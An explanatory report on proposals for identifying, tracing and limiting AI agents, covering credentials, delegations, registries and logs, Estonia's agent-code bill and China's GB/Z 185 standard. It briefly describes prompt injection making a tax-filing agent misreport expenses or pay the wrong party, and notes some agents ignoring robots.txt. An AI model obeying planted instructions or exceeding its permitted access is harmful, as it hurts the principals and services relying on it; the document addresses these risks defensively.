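# Governance bodies for verifying AI agent identity and enforcing limits on AI use

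## What it takes to identify, trace and limit an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as buying goods, filing documents or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. It acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. The provider is the company or person that offers or operates the agent. The relying party is the shop, bank or public office that must decide whether to deal with it. Governments, technical bodies and researchers have proposed several ways to help relying parties decide, including national registers of agents, registration of the companies behind them, and shared technical standards. These proposals all draw on a few concepts from computer security, most of which can be illustrated with one ordinary task.

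Mark Sawade, chief information officer of the Australian Taxation Office, told a conference that he expects people eventually to ask a personal agent to fill out their tax return, Information Age reported in *Can you do my tax?* (2026). Jonathon Thorpe, deputy chief executive of Services Australia, which delivers the country's welfare and health programmes, told the same conference that the trouble starts with proving who someone is, and that "we don't have the plumbing necessary for agentic identity."

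### Filing with the person's own password

Suppose Ruth, a self-employed translator in Britain, owes £2,300 in income tax. She gives her agent the passwords for her tax account and her online banking and asks it to file the return and pay the bill. The agent logs in to the tax office's website as Ruth, completes the return and submits it. It then logs in to her bank, Ruth gives it the code the bank sends to her phone, and it makes the payment.

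The tax office now has a record that someone logged in to Ruth's account with the right password, along with the time, the internet address and the return. The bank has a record of a customer who logged in and paid her tax. Neither record shows that an agent was involved. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that where a service already requires users to log in, an agent's actions are attributed to the user by default. A suspicious bank could look for inhuman typing speed or use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. But CAPTCHAs are unreliable, and typing speed is at best a clue that software is at work and doesn't show whose software it is.

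Suppose the return claims £14,000 of travel expenses when the receipts add up to £1,400, and a year later an investigator wants to know why. Ruth may have given the wrong figure, or the agent may have misread a receipt. One of the documents the agent read may have contained hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection. Or somebody may have stolen the password, and the agent wasn't involved. The tax office's records could look much the same in all four cases. The provider may have better records, since it runs the agent and can in principle see all its inputs and outputs. But *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that some companies offer business customers a service that keeps no logs of inputs or outputs. The investigator would also first have to find out which provider to ask, and nobody at the tax office could tell her.

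The password also gives the agent far too much access. It lets the agent do everything Ruth can do in the account, and it has no expiry date. To stop the agent, she has to change the password.

HMRC (2026), the UK tax office, ruled in a policy paper of 27 May 2026 that nobody may use someone else's sign-in details, by hand or by automated means, and that software developers must never request or collect them. It also bars automation tools from navigating Government Gateway, its sign-in system, or entering data into it. The Australian Government's *How to use AI this tax time* gives milder advice, which is not to paste a login or a tax file number into a public chatbot. Such rules are sensible, but they are hard to police because the tax office cannot tell an agent using Ruth's login from Ruth herself.

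### Filing with a credential and a delegation

HMRC already has a better arrangement for human tax advisers, whom it calls tax agents. Advisers have their own sign-in details and may see a client's data only with the client's authorisation. HMRC's *Authorise an agent for certain taxes through your business tax account* explains how a client gives it. She signs in, chooses the tax, enters the adviser's identifier, checks the details and confirms. She can remove the adviser later. Very little in this design depends on the adviser being human, so we can imagine Ruth's software in the adviser's place.

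The agent first needs an **identifier**, a unique name or number, such as 7Q41, that picks out one agent, person or company. An identifier alone doesn't prove who is using it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ORCID, the number that researchers attach to their publications. Each number refers to one researcher, but there is no reliable way to check that whoever quotes it is that researcher. Similarly, any attacker can copy an AI system's name into a request.

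Proving a claim, such as control of an identifier, requires a **credential**, which is a signed digital statement or the key used to sign it. For example, the provider might hold a secret key for 7Q41 and sign the agent's requests with it. The tax office checks each signature against the matching public key, which it finds in a **registry**, the authoritative list of identifiers and who is responsible for them. Nobody can produce a signature that passes this check without the secret key.

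That check establishes who the agent is and is called **authentication**. The tax office must also check what 7Q41 is allowed to do, which is **authorisation**. It does this by consulting the **delegation**, a record of the authority Ruth has granted, with a scope and an end date. 7Q41 may file one income tax return for 2025–26, may not change personal details, and must stop on 31 January 2027. An agent can pass the first check and fail the second, as 7Q41 would if it proved its identity but tried to file the neighbour's return.

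Ruth sets up a separate delegation at the bank for one payment to HMRC of no more than £2,500. If a hidden instruction makes the agent try to pay someone else, the bank refuses the payment, and its staff don't need to know how the agent went wrong.

Both offices also write an entry in an **action log**, a time-stamped record of what the agent did, for whom and under which authority. The investigator starts from the tax office's entry, looks up 7Q41 in the registry to find the provider, and asks the provider for its own log of what the agent read and did. If the provider kept one, it should show the misread receipt or the hidden instruction. The bank's entry has the same identifier, so she can match the payment to the return.

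A shared identifier matters here because an access token, the usual substitute, generally identifies a user or a device, and only at one service. Software often connects to a service with such a token so that the user doesn't have to hand over a password. HMRC (2026) prefers outside software to connect through its programming interfaces, and holds developers who do so to terms on customer authorisation and fraud prevention. An agent that files this way avoids the password problem. But Chan and colleagues observe that tokens issued under OAuth, the common standard, cannot be used to link what an agent does at the tax office to what it does at the bank, or to link a sub-agent, a helper that an agent starts for part of a job, to the agent that started it.

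**Revocation** means withdrawing a credential or a delegation so that relying parties stop accepting it. Ruth can withdraw her delegation, and the agent's next request fails while her own login keeps working. If a thief copies the secret key, the provider or the registry can revoke the credential itself, which stops 7Q41 for every principal at once. A revocation takes effect only once a relying party checks for it.

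None of this guarantees that the return is correct, because an agent with a perfect credential can still misread a receipt. Thorpe also pointed out that a person may set up an agent without appropriate guardrails, and that the government's responsibility in that case is unsettled. A good log gives the parties evidence for a dispute, but someone still has to decide who pays.

### Three jobs for a governance body

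A governance body might verify the identity of AI agents. Chan et al.'s *IDs for AI Systems* lists what a party needs before it can rely on an agent's ID. The ID must arrive unaltered, come from its claimed issuer, and belong to the agent that presents it. Existing tools help with these requirements, including encryption in transit, digital signatures, and standards that bind a digital object to a piece of content. But the relying party must also trust the issuer, and the main reason to involve an institution is that cryptography can't provide this trust.

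The institution could be a **registrar**, which checks applicants and enters them in a registry, or a **certifier**, an independent body that assesses agents or providers against a standard. Registration need not make the principal's identity public. Chan and colleagues compare the link between an agent and a legal person to a car's number plate, and suggest that a trusted intermediary might hold the name and release it only when needed, such as for legal action. They also describe how certification failed at TRUSTe (later TrustArc), which certified websites' privacy policies but often made none of the checks it advertised. The sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

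A body might also **keep records, or require others to keep them**. A duty to keep logs helps investigators most when it falls on the provider, which can see all of an agent's work, while the tax office and the bank each see only their own part. *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that European identity law assumes only humans and organisations act online, and that policymakers cannot assign responsibility without a reliable record of what agents do. Such records raise privacy concerns. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, acknowledges that once agents do much of a person's business, information about the agents is close to information about the person, and governments or providers could abuse it. The paper suggests recording more detail for riskier activities.

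The remaining job is to **enforce usage limits**, the rules on what an agent may do, how much it may do or spend, or in which fields people may use it. The most familiar limits are on actions, such as a rule that Ruth's agent may file a return but not change her address. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media authority, advises organisations to set such limits at the planning stage, for example by restricting an agent's access to tools and outside systems.

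Limits on amounts, such as the size of a payment, the number of requests, the computing power an agent uses or the number of sub-agents it runs, are well suited to automatic checks. Chan and colleagues propose that an unusually large transaction could trigger a pause until the provider confirms the user's approval, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud.

Limits by field of use would keep agents out of certain kinds of work, or admit them on stricter terms. Financial trading is one candidate, where the same authors think it may be desirable to monitor agents at least as strictly as human traders. These limits are harder to apply at the moment of action than spending limits. A bank can compare a payment with a ceiling, but a mail server handles an email about a drug dose the same way as one about a restaurant booking. In practice, such a rule has to bind the provider, or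 the hospitals and brokers that let agents in.

To enforce its limits, a governance body also needs a penalty for breaking them. The penalty unique to registries is **deregistration**, which removes an agent from the registry and ends its access to services that require registration. This penalty is weak when few services require registration.

### From research proposal to common principle

Much of this vocabulary comes from three papers whose lead author is Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. *Visibility into AI Agents*, from January 2024, assessed identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs. The paper states that it does not call for immediate adoption of these measures.

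*IDs for AI Systems* followed in June 2024 and proposed identifying each instance of a system, roughly one chat session with one user. Two instances of the same system can behave quite differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. An instance ID is like an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one Boeing 747 and links it to its history of maintenance and incidents. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, chiefly where agents move money or contact people, and wanted services to stay open to instances without an ID.

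In January 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* made identity part of a larger set of shared systems that would also shape how agents deal with others and help detect and undo harm. It argued that agents will need these systems as the internet needs its protocols. It also acknowledged that an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes helps its first user straight away.

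More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which grew out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. A companion report on managing the risks of agents names "traceable identity" as one of ten principles, which it defines as using unique, verifiable identifiers together with credentials that have a defined scope and a time limit and that the agent cannot pass on. These should let counterparties verify whom they are dealing with, let investigators attribute actions afterwards, and help people intervene when an agent malfunctions or causes harm.

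The companion report divides the work among companies according to what each controls. Agent developers build the systems that issue credentials, and design delegation so that an agent carries verifiable proof of who authorised it and for what. Deployers, the organisations that use an agent in a particular setting, adapt the identity rules to that setting and maintain credentials, which includes having agents attested again when the underlying model changes. Model developers must signal such changes. Cloud platforms tie credentials to a trusted computing environment, so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere.

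For Ruth, the developer would build a way to prove her delegation, and the company running the service would keep 7Q41's credential current. If the agent stays on after filing to watch for a refund, the report calls for organisations to have a clear policy on whether its credential expires, transfers or needs her fresh approval. In practice, some systems create and destroy agents too quickly for lasting credentials to work, and some popular agents ignore even robots.txt, the file listing what automated visitors to a website should leave alone. The division of labour also leaves open who would make a company do its share.

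As of late 2026, there are five approaches to identifying, tracing and limiting AI agents. Estonia plans a state-issued code tied to a person, and China plans a national code for each agent. A proposal in the United States would have a regulator register providers. Technical bodies could run a registry like those for internet domain names. The fifth approach is to create no new body and rely on companies, contracts and courts. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan argues that private actors are well placed to supply most of the necessary systems, though governments may have an important role. The approaches differ on whether to register the person, the provider or each running agent, and on what a registry can do about unregistered agents. They also differ on how much to record, who may read the records, which powers are needed to enforce limits,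 and whether one country's registry can reach agents run from another. Anyone proposing a new body also has to explain who would have the right to run it and who would check its work.

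## Estonia's plan for a state-issued code tied to a person

Estonia plans to let people register a second official code for use by an AI agent, so that a tax office or bank can tell the person from the software. Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved the idea in June 2026, and the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November. Estonia already has a common identifier for every resident, a network that connects its databases, and a working system of delegation. Most countries would have to build much of this before they could try a similar plan.

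The code is meant to solve the password problem from Ruth's tax return. If the agent had its own code, people would no longer have to give a bot their entire digital identity, as Alina Maria Stan explained in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (2026).

### An address that proves nothing

Luukas Ilves's *Built for Delegation* (2026) makes the fullest case for the plan. Ilves is a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, but he wrote the essay in his own name and says it does not reflect government policy.

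Ilves starts from the *isikukood*, the eleven-digit personal code that every Estonian resident has. State registries, banks, pharmacies and school portals all file their records under this code, so records from any two of them can be matched to the same person. Ilves compares the code to an address. It appears openly on invoices and class lists, and a thief gains nothing by learning it, because getting into an account also requires the passcodes and the owner's ID card or one of its phone-based equivalents, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. The code therefore serves only as an identifier, and the card and phone apps supply the credentials. Ilves adds that Americans in particular find it hard to believe that such a number can circulate openly without contributing to identity theft.

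The databases exchange data over a network called X-Road. When one office needs a fact that another office holds, its system sends a query about the person with that code. X-Road carries several billion queries a year, the vast majority of them between machines. Estonian offices have therefore long dealt with software, but they can't yet recognise software that acts for a citizen.

Estonia's identity system can recognise people who act for others, which is the feature that matters most for agents. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, using rights the company has granted her rather than the owner's login. Parents can see their children's prescriptions. A company can let one employee view its bank account and another prepare payments, while only a board member may approve payments above a threshold. Ilves counts more than 191 separate permissions that he could grant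 for tax and customs reporting alone.

Estonians call such a grant a mandate, and it is a delegation in the sense used so far. Each mandate records who grants the authority, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends. Both parties are identified by codes, either a person's or a company's. So when the accountant files a return, the tax board's system can distinguish her from the owner and check what the owner has allowed her to do and when her authority ends. If the owner has an agent do the same job through the owner's login, the system has none of this information and identifies only the owner.

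Ilves argues that the only difference is in the table. Software can already reconcile the statements and draft the declaration, but it has no code to enter in the second column. If the state issues one, the rest of the system can stay mostly unchanged.

This is a strong argument, and comparison with the British arrangement makes it stronger. HMRC lets Ruth authorise a human adviser, but the identifier she enters there doesn't work at her bank. An Estonian code would be the same at both, so an investigator could link the agent's actions across them, and no office would have to invent its own scheme for agents.

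### How an agent would file the return

In the design Ilves described in August, a person who wants an AI agent to act for them, for example by filing their Estonian tax return, first asks the state for a linked code. This code has the same format as a personal code but comes from a visibly different series. The working assumption is that these codes will begin with 9. The first digit of a personal code normally gives the holder's sex and century of birth, and no living person's code begins with 9, so a clerk or a program could immediately recognize that the code belongs to an agent. Databases that store personal codes could store these codes too, but programs that calculate people's ages from their codes would need a correction.

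The state then enters the new code in a registry separate from the registry of people, and binds it there to Ruth.

Next, Ruth attaches mandates to the code. The Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) proposes letting owners set limits, for example that an agent may only view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment, or act within a set financial limit. Ruth might let the agent submit one income tax return and draw up one payment to the tax board for her to approve.

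The remaining steps can follow the accountant's example. The agent connects to the tax board and presents its code, with proof that it is entitled to use the code. The board's system looks for a mandate from Ruth to that code, finds that it covers income tax returns and has not expired, and accepts the return. The board's log shows a code beginning with 9, so anyone checking later can tell that a machine, not Ruth, filed the return.

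Ruth can stop the agent by withdrawing the mandate or giving up the linked code. The next time the tax board checks the table, it refuses the agent.

The code belongs to Ruth's software in general, not to a particular agent. Ilves calls it a digital twin of the individual and asks his readers for a better term. He takes the reasoning from Taavi Kotka, another former government chief information officer, who pointed out that someone may use dozens of agents and versions in a single day. Nobody wants to register each one. With one lasting code, Ruth can change providers and keep her mandates.

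If two of a person's agents share the code, the tax board cannot tell from its log which agent misread a receipt, or which company made that agent, unless the registry also lists the agents behind the code. Estonia has chosen to list people, but there is a wider dispute over whether registries should list people, providers or running agents.

In law, an agent with a code would remain a tool that somebody uses, which much of the early coverage missed. Bloomberg reported in a June headline that Estonia was granting legal rights to AI bots, and a former minister wrote of the world's first official non-human member of society. Ilves replies that nobody now aims to give agents rights or legal personhood.

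### The plan shrinks

The proposal came from the Eesti.ai advisory board, which Michal had set up. He announced his approval in a post on 16 June, calling the code an "AI personal identification code." ERR News reproduced the post in *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). The next day, the government said in broad terms that agents would act for people, companies or organisations, within clear limits and in a way that others could verify and audit.

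In September, Liina Vahtras, Estonia's minister of economic affairs and industry, published *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (2026) in the technology press. The article discussed what a registration framework for agents could look like and, as its title suggests, focused on companies. Vahtras had earlier run e-Residency, the programme that gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity and so extends the identity system beyond the people it was first meant for.

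By October there was a draft law, much narrower than the June plan. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), the initial plan would have let both individuals and companies register agents, with several allowed per person. Under the draft, only individuals could register agents, and only one each. The government would see how that worked before going further.

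Beginning this way is reasonable because a private person with one agent is the simplest kind of owner, and it is clear who gave the agent its instructions. In a company, any of several employees could have given them, and the registry would have to track employees as they joined and left. A small trial also limits the damage from a bad design.

But leaving out companies excludes the example that makes the plan attractive, the accountant who acts for a firm. Firms have the most elaborate mandates, file the most paperwork, and probably stand to gain the most from an agent that does their books. Under the October draft, a bakery could not register a code for a bookkeeping agent to file its VAT return. The baker could register one in his own name, but the law would then have to specify whether he may delegate his authority to act for the bakery to software. Although this question is familiar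 for human employees, somebody would have to answer it afresh for agents.

The limit of one agent per person is less serious if the law follows Kotka and treats the code as a single identity for whatever software a person uses. If "one agent" means one product, Ruth might have to choose between an agent that does her taxes and one that watches her bank balance, or let one agent do both with a wider mandate than either job needs.

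### Twelve days for comment

Other bodies had 12 days to comment on the draft, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* ("Economy minister wants to speed up adoption of law on AI agents, critics urge caution", 2026) in the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости. By 19 October, practitioners, state agencies and lawyers had already criticised the draft, while the other ministries had not commented.

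The most damaging reply came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state. According to Daily Baltic, Cybernetica sent 11 pages of comments, calling the proposal incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared. It warned that adopting the draft unchanged could be dangerous and advised the ministries not to approve it. No ministry approved it by the deadline. The only government body to approve the draft was the State Chancellery, the prime minister's support office, which had published the June announcement.

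The missed deadline is weak evidence about the quality of the draft, since 12 days is very little time for a ministry to study a change to the identity system. It does mean the draft went forward without the support one would normally want for such a bill.

Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, objected on technical grounds that registration alone does not make an agent secure. He argued that an agent must also be able to prove its identity and sign documents about as securely as a person can with an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. If its security were weaker and users gave it broad authority, overall security could fall.

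To get into Ruth's tax account today, a thief needs her card or phone and her passcodes. Suppose she registers an agent that proves its identity with a key stored on a provider's server, and grants it most of her own permissions. The thief can then attack the server instead, and if he gets in, he may also find the keys of many other customers. Ruth's card is as secure as before, but it no longer protects her account because the server is an easier way in.

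Matching the ID card's level of security is hard, because the card requires a person to be present and type a passcode. Agents are attractive because they can work while their owners are asleep. But if the software can use its key unattended, anyone who takes over the software can use the key too. The owner could instead confirm each step by phone, but the agent would then save less trouble.

The harm Ansper warns of requires both weak security and broad authority, and the government can control the second. If Ruth's agent may prepare a payment but never approve one, a thief with its key can do little more than leave a suspicious draft in her bank account. Estonian company accounts already divide these tasks between employees. A law could require strong credentials for mandates to sign or pay and accept weaker ones for mandates to view or prepare, although viewing can also do harm when the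 records are medical.

The benefit of a code also depends on what people would do without one. Someone who already approves a login on her phone and then leaves an agent to work in the open session lets it do anything the session allows. A code with a narrow mandate would be safer for her, even with a mediocre key. But it could increase the risk for someone who would never have let an agent use her tax account and does so only because the state now offers an official way. Nobody knows how many Estonians are in each group, though a trial with individuals might give some idea.

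### The minister's reply

Vahtras defended the plan with everyday examples. She said people already use agents to go through their emails, bank balances and mobile phone plans, and agents can find a cheaper flight, choose a seat and pay. The user may hand over credit card details for this, which is a security risk and, in her view, a reason for the state to regulate. She also said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents identities of their own.

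The last point is a fair answer to the headlines about legal rights, but it doesn't answer Ansper, because her own aim depends on what he asks for. The new code would be an identifier in the same format as the personal code, and Ilves says people may know a personal code without being able to do anything with it. If the same is true of codes beginning with 9, such a code on a tax return proves nothing until the sender also proves a right to use it. Otherwise, a stranger could quote the code of Ruth's agent, or Ruth could file a false return herself under the agent's code and later blame the agent.

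Ilves wrote his essay two months before Cybernetica's comments became news, so he was not replying to them. But the essay describes a linked identity that software can "authenticate as and act through," which is more than a number in a registry. He and Ansper seem to agree on what a sound system would contain. Ansper objects that the draft offered the registration without the security, and Ilves's essay does not defend the draft on that point.

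### What the cabinet approved

Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November. Odd Inge Teige reported in *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026) that the bill would amend the Public Information Act and let people register a unique agent code. It still has to pass the parliament, the Riigikogu, to become law.

According to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), the government has approved the creation of the code, which is meant to show whether a person or that person's agent carried out an action. It is also meant to guarantee that what agents do is safe, controlled and linked to a specific person. A registry can supply the link. Control would come from the mandates and the systems that check them, and no code can make an agent's work safe, as the misread receipt shows. The newspaper reports that supporters called the plan a bold step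 and critics called it a PR stunt.

Liability is the largest unresolved issue. Michal said in June that it must be clear "who is ultimately responsible," and ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* raised the question of who is liable when software makes a mistake. Neither the June announcement nor Daily Baltic's account of the October draft answers it. The code does not settle it either, because it leads to the person who used the agent, who may be the victim of the mistake.

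The comparison with the accountant fails here because the table of mandates no longer contains two people. If an accountant files a wrong return, the client can complain to her, refuse to pay her or sue her. When Ruth grants a mandate to her own linked code, both columns of the table identify Ruth. The table shows that a machine acted and what it was allowed to do, but it lists no second party to hold responsible. The obvious candidate is the provider, which a code tied to a person need not mention. If Ruth's agent turns £1,400 of expenses into £14,000, the tax board will presumably hold Ruth responsible, and whether she can recover anything will depend on her contract with a company that may not appear in the registry.

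The bill's registry also needs an operator. Daily Baltic reports that authorities could use the shared registry of codes to check on whose behalf an agent is acting, but it does not name the body that would run it. The choice of operator affects how well revocation works. If a thief copies the key to Ruth's agent on a Saturday night, somebody must be on duty to block the code, and the tax board and the bank must learn that it is blocked before the thief uses the key.

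The economy minister presented the agent bill. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) describes a separate bill to amend the same Act, from Liisa Pakosta, the minister responsible for justice and digital affairs. The data tracker shows people which state bodies have looked at their personal data, and is unrelated to agents. Pakosta says that it has helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, which is some evidence that people make good use of a record when they can see it. The service has been available since 2017 but covers only 22 databases because agencies join voluntarily. Her bill would extend it to about 300.

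An agent code could easily go the same way. It is useful only where the receiving system can interpret the 9, looks up the mandate and rejects anything outside it. If each office can choose whether to run these checks, Ruth could hold a valid code for years and still have to give her agent her own login at most places she deals with. Of Vahtras's examples, the bank balance is feasible because Estonian banks already file their records under the personal code. The flight is harder because a foreign airline has no such records and would first need a reason to recognise an Estonian code.

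## China's plan for a national code for each agent

Chinese officials want each AI agent to have its own code under a national standard, because agents from different companies often can't work together. The codes are meant to help agents find, recognise and trust one another, and to let investigators trace what each agent did. By late July 2026 more than 2,000 agents had codes, but the standard is voluntary. Estonia, by contrast, designed its code to help a tax office tell a person from her software.

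### Why a state would number agents

Suppose a furniture maker in Foshan asks its purchasing agent to book a lorry to Shanghai. The cheapest haulier takes bookings through its own agent, which another company built. The purchasing agent has to find the haulier's agent, learn what it can do, check that it isn't an impostor, and send the booking in a form it can read.

If vendors settled all this in pairs, ten vendors would need 45 separate arrangements, and a hundred would need 4,950. With a common standard, each vendor adapts its agents once. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) similarly attributes high adaptation costs and poor cooperation between agents to the lack of common rules. American companies have introduced two protocols, MCP and A2A, to connect agents with tools and with each other, but the ministry argues that the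 industry has not agreed on them and that they don't fully meet its needs.

Such a system also makes agents traceable with little extra work. If the haulier's agent can recognise the purchasing agent by its code, an investigator can use the same code when a booking goes wrong. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official listed the government's worries as privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents. The same official cited a target set in August 2025, when China's cabinet, the State Council, called for more than 70 per cent adoption of agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027. That target gives the government good reason to want agents that can work together and be traced when something goes wrong.

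The argument from cost supports a common standard, but not necessarily one written by a state. Industry groups also write standards, and Huawei has joined a Linux Foundation group that works on agent protocols. The argument from trust is a stronger reason for a state role, because someone has to check that the haulier's agent really belongs to the haulier, and the market regulator that announced the Chinese standard also oversees company registration.

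### The Implementation Opinions of May 2026

China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration), its economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission) and its industry ministry published a joint policy on agents on 8 May 2026. Its title is *Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation. Most of the document's 38 items promote agents, with 19 suggested fields of use, from farming to court paperwork. Three items matter most for identity and limits.

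Item 4 proposes **agent registration platforms**, which would manage agents' digital identities and let agents search for one another by what they can do. The platforms would also record who developed each agent, how it is deployed, which interfaces it uses and which compliance certificates it has. The furniture maker's agent could search a platform for hauliers, and the haulier could look up who built the agent that is asking for a lorry.

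Item 6 sorts decisions into three classes: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. As an illustration, the furniture maker's agent might leave a yearly contract to the owner, book a lorry for up to 5,000 yuan with the owner's authorisation, and compare quotes unprompted. The Opinions do not assign particular decisions to the classes, but call for officials and industry to define the boundaries.

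Users also keep the right to know what an agent decides by itself, and the final say over those decisions. The final say is hard to guarantee, because once the lorry has left Foshan it is worth little unless the owner can cancel the booking at a reasonable price. Guaranteeing it would require either a pause before the agent acts or a way to undo the action afterwards, and a pause before every action would turn the third class into the second.

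Item 11 sets stricter terms for riskier uses. In "sensitive sectors and key industries," the Cyberspace Administration and each sector's regulator are to decide which uses are permissible, then require filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the government would rely on companies' assessments of their own compliance, reports to the authorities, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

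The Opinions don't define the sensitive sectors, but Geopolitechs expects the stricter treatment to apply to agents in finance, healthcare, government services, the courts, transport, energy and public security. A general-purpose agent will be hard to classify. The furniture maker's software, for example, does office work when it compares quotes and something closer to finance when it applies for credit to pay the haulier.

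Recall gives a registry a practical use. A carmaker can recall a model with faulty brakes because it knows which cars have them and who bought those cars. A regulator would need similar information to recall a faulty medical agent, and a code linking each agent to its developer and version could provide it.

The Opinions also cover problems that an identity system can't solve, such as emotional dependence on agents among minors and the elderly. This concern is consistent with China's existing limits on minors' gaming. For key uses, the three bodies suggest exploring blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter unnoticed, to make agents' behaviour traceable. They also want industry bodies to run a voluntary credit rating for companies in the agent business, in which false advertising and hidden defects would count against a company.

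### The seven parts of GB/Z 185-2026

A separate series of national standards, *Artificial Intelligence — Agent Interconnection* (GB/Z 185-2026), sets out the technical design. The State Administration for Market Regulation announced the series on 26 June. Ma's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* ("*Agent Interconnection* series of eight national standards officially released") says that the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state body, led the drafting with partners that included Huawei, Tsinghua University and the software company Inspur. Securities Times' *智能体互联“国标”发布 将统一身份认证、全程追溯* (2026) ("National standard for agent interconnection to unify authentication and tracing") reports that more than 100 experts took part, and that the drafters received over 600 public comments and tested the core functions on a prototype.

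**Part 1** sets out the overall architecture, which has five domains. Tasks start and results arrive in the user domain, and the agent domain contains the agents. The management domain provides identities, credentials and authentication. The interconnection domain helps agents find each other and routes their messages, and the resource domain gives them access to tools and outside data. Because identity is separate from message routing, different organisations could run the two.

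**Part 2** covers the identity code. An identity registration service provider (a registrar, in the terms used so far) allocates the codes, and each code belongs to exactly one agent. The ministry describes the codes as hierarchical, which generally means that each successive part narrows down what the code refers to, as a telephone number runs from country to area to line. The ministry's explanation doesn't list the levels, so it is unclear whether the haulier could read the vendor's name from the code or would have to look it up.

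**Part 3** explains how an agent gets its code and how others check it. The developer or operator applies, and the registrar verifies the agent. If the agent passes, the registrar opens an account for it, allocates a code and issues credentials. The registrar can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the account. Suspension usefully adds to the revocation described earlier, because a registrar that suspects a stolen key can stop an agent temporarily without ending its registration.

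When two agents meet, each must authenticate the other before doing anything else. The purchasing agent and the haulier's agent check each other's credentials. An impostor that has only copied the haulier's code should fail this check, just as a stranger who knows an Estonian's personal code still can't get into her account. The result helps determine what each agent lets the other do.

The remaining parts cover how agents do their work. **Part 4** specifies how an agent describes its capabilities, and how its operator registers, publishes and updates the description. **Part 5** covers discovery, in which the purchasing agent searches those descriptions for an agent that offers road freight to Shanghai. **Part 6** covers how agents interact, in pairs, in groups or in a mixture of both. A large order might need a group, with one agent for the lorry, another for the warehouse and a third for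 insurance. **Part 7** covers calls to outside tools, such as a map service that the haulier's agent uses to plan the route.

This is close to the arrangement for Ruth's agent 7Q41, with an identifier, a credential behind it and a registry that can withdraw both. Its weak point is recording what the principal has authorised. Estonia's table of mandates records who authorised the software and for what. The ministry's explanation of GB/Z 185 mentions authorisation between agents but describes no comparable record of what the furniture maker has allowed its agent to do. The haulier can therefore be sure which agent booked the lorry without knowing whether it had permission to spend the money.

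Checking an agent's capability description also does not establish that the agent works well. Ministry of Industry and Information Technology officials expect users to be able to see an agent's "trust level," but an agent with a genuine identity can still have a description that overstates its abilities. The Opinions call for third-party testing to help users choose, which certifiers would carry out.

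### The first 2,000 codes

In July 2026 the organisers of a conference in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district held a ceremony marking the first issue of codes. By then they had given codes to more than 2,000 agents in key industries, according to CCTV News' *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) ("Identity cards for AI! China's first agent interconnection standards released"). They also plan to promote the standard abroad.

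The 2,000 codes show little more than that registrars can issue them. At the June press conference, an industry ministry official said more than 50 companies were running pilots, so 2,000 codes could come from about 40 agents at each. A better measure of progress would be how many services check agents for a code and refuse those without one.

China has already put similar codes on many more robots than agents. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) describes a 29-digit code that passers-by can scan to see a humanoid robot's manufacturer, model and production date. More than 28,000 robots have one, according to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*. But robots are much easier to number than agents, because a factory makes each robot once, while an agent can be copied in a second or start ten more agents to help it with a job.

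In October, a second state institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), began trial operation of its own identity network for agents and invited companies, universities and developers to apply, Securities Times reported in *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* (2026) ("CAICT opens its agent identifier and identity network to the public"). The network offers registration, identity checks and search, much the same services that item 4 of the Opinions asks officials to explore. The announcement doesn't mention GB/Z 185, so it is unclear whether an agent registered with the academy would also have a national code. Unless each registry recognised the other's entries, the two systems would recreate the incompatibility that the standard was supposed to remove.

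### What binds companies today

Very little of this is compulsory. The prefix GB/Z marks a guiding technical document, while GB alone marks a mandatory national standard and GB/T a recommended one. Zhu Meina, a deputy director in the market regulator's standards department, said the regulator chose this form because the industry is still young. It allows for several technical approaches and leaves room for trial and error. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports a unified identity framework for all AI agents, which the standard aims for but does not yet require.

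Zhu also said that the regulator would make the identity-code standards mandatory at a suitable time, but she gave no date. She said it would speed up work on standards for auditing agents and for transactions between them. A mandatory standard could require every agent to have a code, which would create a national register of agents, or it could leave codes optional and only require that any code follow the national format.

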